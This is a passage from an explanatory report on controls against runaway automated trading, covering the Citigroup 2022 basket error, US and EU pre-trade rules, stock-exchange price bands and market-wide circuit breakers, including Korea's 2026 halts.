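Another finding is that some firms run several separate control systems without adding up the activity across them. A customer can then send an excessive number of messages through different connections while staying within the limit on each. J.P. Morgan's duplicate check would have allowed this. FINRA also criticises firms that let an exchange or trading platform set their thresholds, or that use a vendor's tool without understanding how it works.

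A check can also lack the data it needs. Interactive Brokers normally used a reference price to cap the price of an order. On 1 October 2020 its system couldn't calculate one for a thinly traded warrant, because nobody was offering to sell and the inputs for the back-up price were missing. The system sent the order without a cap, and it traded 124% away from the previous close, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq fines Interactive Brokers for incorrectly processing five corporate actions*. FINRA suggests having substitutes ready, such as the last sale or the previous day's close. The firm still has to decide what happens when every substitute is unavailable, and blocking the order is the safer default.

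When a program splits up a large order, FINRA also suggests comparing every piece with the quote at the time of the first one, which shows how far the whole order has moved the price. If the program compares each piece with the latest quote instead, every piece looks reasonable because the program's own buying has raised that quote.

### The European list

The European Union's equivalent is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which contains the chapter on resilience discussed earlier. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and it is more specific than the American rule about which controls a firm must have. Among other controls, it requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range. Firms must also have maximum values and volumes for each order, a limit on the number of messages sent to a market, the throttle on repeated executions described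 earlier, and a kill switch that works on every market at once.

The US rule does not mention a throttle or a kill switch, though a throttle would have been a suitable control for Knight's runaway router. Like the US rule, the European rules require a firm that lets customers trade through its connection to be the only one able to set or modify the limits.

The European rules also let firms set their own limits, so they can fail in the same way as the American rule. UK regulators fined Citigroup for a 2022 accident in which limits were too high or traders could dismiss them with a click.

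### Objections to the rule

Most of the 47 comment letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim, but some firms thought it went too far. They saw naked access as the real danger and expected checks on ordinary brokerage and brokers' own trading to be costly and redundant. The SEC replied that malfunctions and typing errors can happen in any kind of trading, and that prudent brokers already had most of the required controls. Knight's accident supports the first point, because the faulty orders came from the firm's own router, but it suggests that the SEC was too optimistic about existing controls.

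Delay was another concern, since customers had bypassed their brokers' systems partly to save time. Several brokers may handle one order, and firms feared that each would have to repeat the checks. The SEC put the duty on the broker with the market connection. Brokers that forward orders between exchanges to obtain better prices were required to run only the check for erroneous orders. The checks still take some time, but because they apply to every broker, none can skip them to attract customers who want speed.

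Commenters also found parts of the rule vague and worried about breaking it unknowingly. The SEC answered that no single standard would suit both a broker serving small investors and one serving high-speed traders, because they need different settings. That is true, but the lack of a single standard leaves firms open to being judged in hindsight. Any threshold that has let an error through will look too high, and the cases against Merrill and J.P. Morgan both rest on particular orders that got through.

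The objection is weak for the worst settings, because 63 days' volume is clearly too much for one order even without hindsight. It is stronger where a firm allowed 5% and the exchange's guideline was 3%, but the guideline was available beforehand and the firm could have recorded a reason for departing from it.

Documenting the reasons for a threshold protects the firm more than the market, because a carefully documented threshold can still be wrong. The rule also penalises only limits that are too loose, yet the thresholds in these cases were far too high. Brokers have a commercial reason to set loose limits, because they lose business immediately when they block a customer's genuine order but lose nothing from a loose limit until something goes wrong. Fines of $70,000 or $85,000 do little to change that incentive.

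## Citigroup, 2022: limits that were set too high or could be clicked away

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage, Citigroup Global Markets, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but mistakenly created orders for $444 billion. Unlike Knight Capital, the firm had automatic checks at several points along the orders' path, and they stopped about 94% of the total. The trader cancelled the remaining orders after 14 minutes, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. It lost $48 million.

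Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the orders almost minute by minute.

### From $58 million to $444 billion

The trader's desk sold derivatives that track share indices, and traded the underlying shares to offset its risk. That morning, on a UK public holiday, the firm received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. The trader set out to hedge part of the resulting position by selling a basket of European shares.

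A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order management system, PTE. Its form accepted the size either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the basket was more than 7,600 times the intended size.

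The trader checked the total, but in a field that calculated it from the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, and an error message instead of the substitute price would have given the trader a reason to look at them.

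PTE then compared the basket with its limits and opened a single pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" rather than "Cancel all", without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed 58 orders. A final confirmation box showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

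The orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's system for executing trades by algorithm. The FCA gives these rounded figures for each stage:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
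| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Almost all of the 284 orders had partly executed before CitiSmart suspended them or the trader cancelled them. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07, after opening a risk report to make sure that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, but the report showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel and succeeded at 9:10:30.

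### No limit on the whole basket

PTE had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, and both regulators treat this as the main failure. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, and in 2022 it was $4 billion. The firm never extended it to the European version of the same software. A $4 billion limit would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it left PTE.

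London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket. The orders in the erroneous basket averaged $1.27 billion, which was below the limit even though the basket was thousands of times too large. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000.

PTE also applied its hard blocks to one order at a time. Each of the 58 orders it stopped exceeded the $2 billion limit, a separate limit of 200 million shares, or both. So many breaches at once most likely meant that something was wrong with the basket, but the software discarded those orders and let the other 291 proceed. A rule that cancelled the entire basket after a certain number of hard blocks would have prevented the accident even without a limit on total value. ESMA now recommends a milder measure for soft limits, in which several triggers together alert the staff who monitor trading.

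PTE also lacked a hard limit on the size of algorithmic orders relative to a stock's average daily trading volume. It had a hard limit of 95% of that volume for orders sent straight to exchanges, but only a soft limit of 30% for orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded that the 95% limit would have blocked every order in the basket.

London also had a soft limit of $100 million on the basket's total value, which Citigroup called the "wave notional". The basket triggered it, but the warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Had the missing hard limit relied on the same data, it would have worked only if it treated an unknown total as a breach. PTE could evidently calculate the total some other way, since the final confirmation displayed it.

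Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London, applied the 95% volume limit to algorithmic orders and cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit is the most important of these changes, because without it 349 orders of just under $250 million could still add up to $87 billion. But $4 billion is high for a desk whose sale of $1.4 billion coincided with a 4% fall in the market, and other controls would still have to catch an erroneous basket of $3.9 billion.

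### A threshold raised for the pandemic

CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. The threshold was 5% from 2015. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, the electronic execution desk raised it to 15% so that the control would not keep interrupting ordinary orders.

Nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next 26 months, although markets had calmed. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that a 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold ("significantly", according to the PRA), but neither estimated by how much. The index fell by less than 5%, so many of the stocks probably would not have triggered the tighter threshold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days.

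Raising the threshold in March 2020 was defensible, but the change should have had an end date. FINRA has found US brokers making the same mistake when they raise a customer's limit for a day and forget to restore it. If the threshold had returned to 5% automatically after, say, a month, someone would have had to justify each extension. ESMA advises firms to retest their controls after a major change in market conditions, which would include the end of a crisis as well as its start.

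Other limits at the firm were also easy to change. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade value in a system that quotes prices to clients. The traders didn't know they needed approval from a risk committee. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but it was not a hard limit by ESMA's standard.

In another case, the firm accidentally switched off a limit. In January 2021 its technology staff disabled a check in the order router that was also performed elsewhere, and a software bug caused the router's control on duplicate orders to be disabled too. Four months later, the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one stock, more than a million in all, until the exchange noticed. As at Knight Capital, a routine change had disabled a working limit, and nobody had retested the limit afterwards.

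### 284 alerts in six seconds

As the orders entered CitiSmart, the system generated an alert for each one above $25 million, and all 284 were above that threshold. The alerts appeared within six seconds on a monitoring screen, where staff could see that they came from one trader on one desk.

The team that normally watched this screen was on scheduled leave. It had handed over at 8:48, eight minutes before the order, to a desk that usually monitored clients' trades. That desk was soon busy answering clients' questions about the falling market. Its own alerts contained the explanation, but its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause.

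A separate risk team also monitored trading, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended for exceeding limits on message rates. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

If the firm sold shares at an even pace, a call to the trader two minutes after the selling began could have limited the sales to about $200 million. The understaffing began before that day, as the FCA found that a position on the monitoring team had been vacant for a year.

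### Why slicing the order reduced the damage

The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which aims for the day's volume-weighted average price. It splits a large order into small pieces and spreads them over the day in proportion to the stock's usual trading volume. Traders use it to avoid moving the price against themselves, but here it also worked as a velocity limit.

About seven and a half hours of trading remained when the algorithm started. Selling $189 billion evenly over that time would have meant selling about $5.8 billion in the first 14 minutes. The firm sold only a quarter of that because CitiSmart suspended most of the orders, mostly through its limits on message rates. These limits don't depend on the value of an order, so the mistaken quantity and the missing price data didn't affect them.

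Other traders saw only small slices of the order, not the $444 billion sale described in press accounts such as Fortune (2024). Slicing the order probably prevented a worse panic, but it also removed one possible safeguard, because small slices can pass under the caps that exchanges set on single orders. In 2018, one exchange rejected a Citigroup order for exceeding €20 million, as the PRA recounts.

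Slicing also didn't make the order harmless, because every order that reached the algorithm was for at least 95% of an average day's volume in its stock. Even a proportionate slice was very large compared with normal trading. Slicing gave the firm time to react, but the firm made about $1.7 million in unwanted sales every second, and most of the people who could have acted did not know there was a problem.

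### Asking a person to confirm

The trader had to confirm the order twice in Citigroup's software. The pop-up was badly designed because it mixed hard and soft warnings, put the most useful one last and let the trader dismiss them all with one click. Better design might not have been enough, because the trader also accepted the final confirmation, which was short and gave the correct total. The notices don't explain why, but the trader had just seen the expected figure of 58 million and may have regarded the remaining boxes as a formality.

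Traders had learned from experience to treat them that way. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed an accurate warning about price limits, and the firm suffered a minor loss. The trader said this pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate. The firm therefore had little means of knowing how often its traders dismissed a warning that mattered.

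An experiment with programmers suggests that attention to approval requests fades quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. In each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

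Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use people approve 97% of requests, but most of those are presumably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people think harder about a whole piece of work than about each step. But Citigroup's final confirmation covered the whole basket and still failed.

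Data from hospital infusion pumps fit the pattern. In a study by Souza and colleagues, warnings about large changes in the infusion rate were twice as common as soft dose warnings, and staff overrode an even higher share of them, 97.8%. The frequency of these warnings may not explain the higher override rate, since nurses often have good reason to change an infusion rate sharply.

ESMA suggested that traders re-enter an order's details before overriding a soft limit. This would slow them down, but it might not have caught this error, because the trader believed that 58 million was the right number and could easily have typed it again. A better check would require the trader to enter the order's total value in dollars and compare that with the software's own calculation. The trader would have entered $58 million, the software would have calculated $444 billion, and the mismatch could have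 stopped the order automatically.

The software should have rejected an order this implausible without asking the trader to confirm it. Confirmation is useful when a person may have information the software lacks, such as that a client really does want an unusually large trade, but no client of this desk could have wanted to sell $444 billion of European shares in a day.

### Penalties and later reviews

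The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The total was about $79 million, well above the trading loss. The PRA's case was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

The FCA calculated its penalty starting from the revenue that desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. The penalty in effect covered the nine years in which the firm had failed to copy a control it already had. The PRA gave weight to its repeated warnings about the firm's trading controls from 2018 onwards. Citigroup had responded to many of them, and an external consultant and its internal auditors had approved some of the fixes.

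The accident also prompted wider checks. ESMA (2024) examined pre-trade controls across the EU and found that most firms had them, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, though some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them.

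That is only partly reassuring, because the review drew heavily on the firms' self-assessments. In June 2018 Citigroup's auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later made the $444 billion error. They found four badly designed but judged that all 19 were operating effectively. The PRA later found that the firm had tested its controls one system at a time and had never sent a bad order through all the systems in sequence to see where it would stop.

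## Stock exchanges: price bands and trading halts

A broker's checks cover only the orders that pass through that broker. An exchange receives everyone's orders, so it can also act when many firms sell at once and each order looks reasonable by itself. Exchanges use price bands to block trades in a single stock that are too far from its recent price, and market-wide halts to stop trading in all stocks after a large fall in an index. They can apply both without knowing whether anyone made a mistake.

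### The bands around a $50 stock

The US bands are a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices, according to *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a study by two SEC economists. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. From June 2010 they paused trading in a stock after a sharp price move, but the pause came only after a bad trade had taken place. The limit up-limit down plan, which replaced those pauses in stages from April 2013, is meant to prevent such trades.

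The exchanges and FINRA set out the method in their *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2016). They have since amended the rules for the open, the close and reopening after a pause, but the basic design is as follows.

A central data processor, which combines prices from all the exchanges, sets a stock's reference price to the average price of its trades over the past five minutes. For stocks above $3, the price bands are 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and some heavily traded funds ("Tier 1"), and 10% for the rest ("Tier 2"). Cheaper stocks get wider bands. For example, a large company's stock with a reference price of $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50.

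The processor keeps calculating the five-minute average but adopts it as the new reference price only when it differs from the current one by at least 1%, and then keeps that price for at least 30 seconds. If the reference price is $50, the bands stay where they are when the average slips to $49.60, but move to about $47.03 and $51.98 when it reaches $49.50.

Suppose someone now sends a very large sell order while the reference is still $50. It trades with every buyer down to $47.50 and then has to stop. The unsold part remains on offer at $47.50. The best remaining bid is, say, $47.20, which the processor marks as non-executable because it is outside the band. The stock is in a "limit state", which can last up to 15 seconds. If buyers take everything on offer at $47.50 or the seller cancels within that time, normal trading continues.

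If neither happens, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it on every venue for five minutes. It then tries to reopen trading with an auction, in which all matching orders trade at one price. That price becomes the new reference, so a stock that reopens at $46 can next trade between $43.70 and $48.30.

The 15-second period is meant to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in value. A price drop caused by a typing error might correct itself in that time, because the seller notices or other traders see a bargain. A drop caused by bad news about the company won't, but the auction then lets the price move.

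The bands stop sudden jumps but not steady declines, because the reference price moves too. When a price falls steadily, the five-minute average is about two and a half minutes behind it. A stock losing 1.5% a minute would stay just inside its 5% band and could fall from $50 to about $40 in 15 minutes without a pause. FINRA's advice to measure every piece of a split order against the first quote addresses the same weakness.

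The best bid can also fall outside the band without starting a limit state. If the best bid is $47, the best offer is $48.50 and the lower band is between them, nobody can sell at $47, but the offer hasn't fallen far enough to start a limit state. Under the plan, this is a "straddle state", and the listing exchange decides whether to declare a pause. Moise and Flaherty counted more than two million straddle states in Tier 2 stocks in under four months. The vast majority ended within five minutes, but over 4,000 lasted longer than half an hour.

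### How the bands have performed

One aim of the plan was to reduce "clearly erroneous" trades, which exchanges cancel afterwards. Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction compared with the earlier single-stock pauses.

The study had no data identifying erroneous trades, so it counted all cancelled trades, including those cancelled for other reasons. Cancellations fell in the first phase of the plan, when only Tier 1 stocks had bands, but they also fell in the stocks without bands, so the bands probably weren't the cause. In the second phase, when every stock had bands, cancellations were higher than they had been under the old pauses. The measure is too rough to rule out that the bands prevented some bad trades, but the results don't support the claim that they did.

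The new system reduced pauses in Tier 1 stocks, while Tier 2 stocks had more. In the second phase, Tier 1 had limit states on 28% of days and pauses on 18%. Tier 2 had both every day. In a stock with few buyers, a moderate order can use up all the bids even within a 10% band.

After a pause, prices tended to return to their earlier bands, which suggests that many pauses came from a temporary shortage of orders rather than from news. This mildly supports using the bands, since they kept people from selling at a poor price during the shortage.

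The hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day, and 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds (about 19%) were paused at least once. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Professional traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When many of the stocks in the basket haven't opened or are paused, those traders can't tell what the fund is worth or hedge their positions. They stop trading or set their buying and selling prices very far apart, and the fund's price soon reaches the edge of its own band.

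Pausing one security makes related ones harder to price. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 big US companies, fell by about a quarter that morning, while another fund tracking the same index was down only about 8% at its lowest. Each fund had its own price bands, reference price and trading pauses.

### Missing and wrong reference prices

Some of the trouble in August 2015 came from the day's first reference price, which was normally the opening auction price. When a security opened without a trade, the plan used the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer. Moise and Flaherty mention that the exchanges' review had to filter out cases where the midpoint was unrealistic.

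A fund worth $50 might have only two quotes at the open, a bid of $20 and an offer of $60, from traders who don't want to commit themselves. The 10% band that then applied to such a fund at the open would be centered on the midpoint, $40, so the fund could trade only between $36 and $44. The limit would have blocked the correct price and allowed wrong ones. The *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* of 2016 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price.

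On 24 January 2023, many stocks on the NYSE began trading without an opening auction, so there was no opening price from which to calculate the bands. Staff had left a backup system running, and when the main system started, it treated the auctions as if they had already taken place. Some large companies' shares swung wildly within minutes. In more than 250 stocks, the exchange later cancelled trades made before the bands appeared.

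Under the 2016 text of the plan, if a stock has no opening price within five minutes, its first reference price is the average of the trades in those five minutes. This is sensible when a normal opening is late, but after a morning like that one, the average would come from trades that no band had checked.

The failure of 3 June 2024 was worse in one respect, because the bands existed but were wrong. The processor for NYSE-listed stocks had installed new software, which published faulty bands. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had closed above $600,000, traded at $185.10. Trading paused in about 40 stocks. The processor's operator switched to a backup site that still had the old software, and the NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades.

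Even a 10% band would have blocked any sale of Berkshire below about $560,000. A second check against the previous day's close, even a loose one, would have caught a price 99.97% lower. The plausibility test that FIA recommends for incoming price data would also have been useful at the processor that calculates the bands. A single processor does this for every venue that trades these stocks, which keeps the venues consistent but also gives them all the same error.

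Overnight trading makes the reference price even harder to set. The plan provides for price bands only during regular trading hours, normally 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, and in February 2025 it approved a 22-hour trading day at NYSE Arca. Both approvals depended on the central processors extending their hours.

Extending the bands as well would not be enough. The plan keeps the old reference price if no trade occurs for five minutes, which is common overnight. A company whose shares closed at $50 might announce bad results at 2 a.m. that make them worth $40. The band would still run from $47.50 to $52.50, and the reopening auction would have few participants to find the new price. A wider band would allow that drop, but it would also allow a larger typing error when the fewest people are watching.

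### Halting the whole market

Market-wide halts are older. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6% in one day. Part of the selling came from programs that automatically sold share-index futures as prices fell, to limit their owners' losses. Each round of sales lowered prices further and triggered more selling. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers to give people time to find buyers and check whether their trading partners could still pay.

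The exchanges adopted the first market-wide trading halt in 1988 and defined its thresholds in points. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12%, stopped trading for an hour. The exchanges later raised the thresholds, but more slowly than the Dow rose. When the halt first triggered, on 27 October 1997, the threshold was 350 points, by then only about 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

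The current thresholds date from 2013 and are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, the three levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

The reference here stays fixed all day, unlike the moving average behind the single-stock bands, so a slow slide triggers the halt just as a sudden drop does. The drawback is that the halt applies whether the fall is a malfunction or a reasonable response to terrible news. Some proposals to stop many AI agents at once copy this design.

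### Why a halt might speed up the fall

Traders know where the thresholds are. Critics of halts argue that this creates a "magnet effect", in which people hurry to sell before trading stops when the market gets close to a threshold, and their selling pushes prices to it.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled the idea formally in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). For example, a fund that has to sell 100,000 shares today would rather sell them in small pieces over several hours, because selling everything at once lowers the price it gets. But if trading may halt in the next few minutes, a fund that waits may not be able to sell at all, so it accepts the worse price and sells now. Other sellers do the same, so sales that would have been spread over the afternoon happen together, and the price falls further than it would have without the rule.

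The strength of this effect depends on how much a halt harms the seller. For most funds, missing 15 minutes of trading is a nuisance, but missing the rest of the day may be a serious problem. The effect should therefore be weak near the US threshold of 7% and much stronger near 20%. Subrahmanyam also considered two linked markets where only one might halt trading. Some traders then move to the other, which makes its prices more volatile.

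Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reached a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, no investor has a fixed quantity to sell. Investors take different amounts of risk, and the bolder ones borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, borrowers can stay solvent by selling a little each time the price falls. They cannot sell during a halt, and the price might be far lower when trading resumes.

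A borrower must therefore cut the position before the halt, to a size that would survive a bad reopening. More cautious investors will hold those shares only at a lower price. Everyone can foresee this, so the price is already lower when a halt becomes likely, and each piece of bad news moves it more than it otherwise would. In the model, the rule makes the market more volatile and the halt threshold easier to reach, even without panic or irrationality.

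Both arguments leave out problems that halts are meant to ease. In the models, traders understand the prices they see, but in 1987 many couldn't tell what was happening, and in 2010 some of the prices were nonsense. The models therefore leave out the benefit of a pause that lets people check their data or find buyers. They show that the magnet effect can arise among sensible investors, but its size has to be measured.

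### Looking for the magnet

The effect of a nearby halt threshold on prices is difficult to measure. A market that has fallen 6% is usually falling for a reason, so it might have reached 7% even without a threshold there. A good test needs a similar fall with no threshold nearby, and such comparisons are rare.

Critics most often cite China's circuit breaker. On 4 January 2016 the country introduced a market-wide breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both levels that day and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first to the second within about a minute of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

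The models predict this when a second threshold is so close to the first and has such serious consequences for anyone who hasn't yet sold. Once the market had fallen 5%, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do it before the market fell another two percentage points. But China's currency was also weakening that week, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors other good reasons to sell. On the following Monday, with no breaker in force, the Shanghai market fell by more than 5%. The design was clearly bad, but we can't tell from two days of trading how much of the fall it caused.

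The American halt of October 1997 had a milder version of the same problem. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow fell 350 points. Within about 25 minutes of reopening, the fall had reached the 550-point threshold, or about 7%, which closed the market early. Again there was nothing to compare it with, but the thresholds had shrunk as a percentage of the index and closed the market unnecessarily.

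The 7% halt triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. These days fit the magnet theory less well:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---:|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index did not reach the second threshold, at 13%, on any of these days, although it came within about one point on 16 March. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, in response to overnight news, which left almost no time for a magnet effect to act as the index approached the threshold. The index approached gradually only on 18 March, and one day is limited evidence. An industry working group reviewed the four halts and concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. The exchanges have since made it permanent.

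The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found no magnet effect in its study of circuit breakers. Its members design and run these halts, so it has an interest in the result.

Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used a stronger design in *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019). They used Nasdaq order data to study the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group, so that events common to both cancel out. They found that traders behaved differently merely because a pause was possible. Both magnet models start with such a change in behaviour, but the change need not push prices to the threshold.

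The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find an appropriate price. Afterwards, volatility rose and the gap between bids and offers widened, which made trading more expensive. This is a fair result if a pause is meant to produce a better price, but it contradicts the usual claim that pauses calm markets.

ESMA's economists came to a partly different conclusion about European venues, where halts mostly apply to single instruments. In their data from 2016, volatility was lower after a halt, but the gap between bids and offers was wider, as it was in the American study. Volatility would probably fall somewhat even without a halt, because halts come at extreme moments, which pass. European venues also use different thresholds and reopening auctions from American ones, so both results could be right for their own markets.

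The studies give good evidence that traders anticipate halts, but only weak evidence that the prospect of a 15-minute halt pushes the whole market down to the threshold that triggers it. The danger seems greatest when a threshold that ends trading for the day lies just beyond another threshold, an arrangement that is easy to avoid.

### South Korea's eleven halts

South Korea had by far the most market-wide halts of 2026. It has separate breakers for its two main share indices, KOSPI for the main market and KOSDAQ for a second market of smaller companies. A halt begins when an index has been at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the three stages as falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and the third closes the market for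 the day. During a halt the exchange accepts cancellations but no new orders, according to 성's *美 CPI 쇼크에 '휘청'⋯코스피·코스닥 나란히 '서킷 브레이커'* (2026).

Press counts of the KOSPI halts disagree, and the confusion began with the Yonhap news agency in July. *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), a Yonhap story in The Korea Times, calls the 13 July halt the seventh of the year. Yonhap's 28 July story, which The Korea Times ran under the same headline, also calls that day's halt the seventh. Yonhap's later counts are all one too low. It called the 29 July halt the eighth and, in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), the 6 November halt the tenth.

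Two other reports support the corrected sequence. *“4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (문, 2026) counts nine KOSPI halts by 29 July. *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (윤, 2026) calls the 6 November halt the eleventh and dates the tenth to 15 October. The correct total up to 6 November is therefore 11. KOSPI had only six halts between the rule's introduction in December 1998 and the end of 2025.

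KOSDAQ had four halts by 29 July and at least one more on 15 October. NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026) counts 29 July as the fourth day on which both KOSDAQ and KOSPI halted, so all of the first four KOSDAQ halts fell on days when KOSPI also halted. Adding the two indices' halts together would count each of those days twice.

Reporters blamed the falls on news, including strikes between the United States and Iran, higher US inflation and doubts about AI spending, which hurt the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. None described a faulty program. The Korean halts therefore tested how a circuit breaker works when real bad news causes prices to fall.

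Prices fell further after one halt and recovered after another. On 28 July KOSPI halted at a loss of about 8% and ended the day down 10.84%. On 29 July it halted at about the same loss but ended the day down only 5.98%. On 6 November it opened 2.2% lower and halted three minutes later. Because a halt requires the index to stay below the 8% line for a full minute, KOSPI must have lost nearly six more percentage points in about two minutes. A magnet effect could produce such a drop, but so could the news from New York, where the Nasdaq had fallen 5.5% overnight.

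The halts on the two indices are also rough evidence on Subrahmanyam's case of linked markets. On 29 July KOSDAQ halted at 12:19, and KOSPI followed 13 minutes later, while KOSDAQ was still closed. On 15 October the gap was about 15 minutes. Sellers shut out of one market may have turned to the other. But both markets were already falling on the same news, and KOSPI halted first on 8 June and 28 July, with KOSDAQ following more than five hours later on 8 June.

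### Pauses on most days of the month

Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which some reports confuse with a halt. It suspends program trading for five minutes and leaves other trading open. For KOSPI, it triggers when futures on the index have moved 5% in either direction for a minute (Im, 2026, *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*). The aim is to stop programs from carrying a sudden move in futures over into share prices.

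Sidecars became routine in 2026. In July they triggered on 14 of the first 20 trading days, by 문's count, and 20 of the 43 KOSPI sidecars up to then were triggered by rises. By 25 November there had been 62, more than the 60 in the previous 24 years, according to 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). These counts don't show that the sidecars failed, since the market might have been more volatile without them, but traders can plan around a pause that comes on most days.

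The current sidecar rules date from 2001, and market experts told Im they are out of date. Fast automated trading is now far more common, and five minutes may be too short to matter. One large program trade or a passing mismatch between futures and shares can also set off the trigger when there is no real disruption. The United States abolished its sidecars in 1999.

Korea's exchange could raise its thresholds, as Citigroup did in March 2020, but they would then be too loose once markets settled. If it tied them to recent volatility instead, they would tighten again automatically. Trading would be interrupted less often in a year like 2026, but the limits would be widest when trading was most volatile, which is also when a malfunction would be hardest to notice.

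## Price floors and ceilings in online shops and electricity markets

Price bands on stock exchanges move with recent trades, whereas online sellers and electricity regulators mostly use fixed floors and ceilings. A fixed limit doesn't move with a runaway price, but it is safe only while the underlying cost or value stays within the range its designers assumed.

### How repricing software follows competitors

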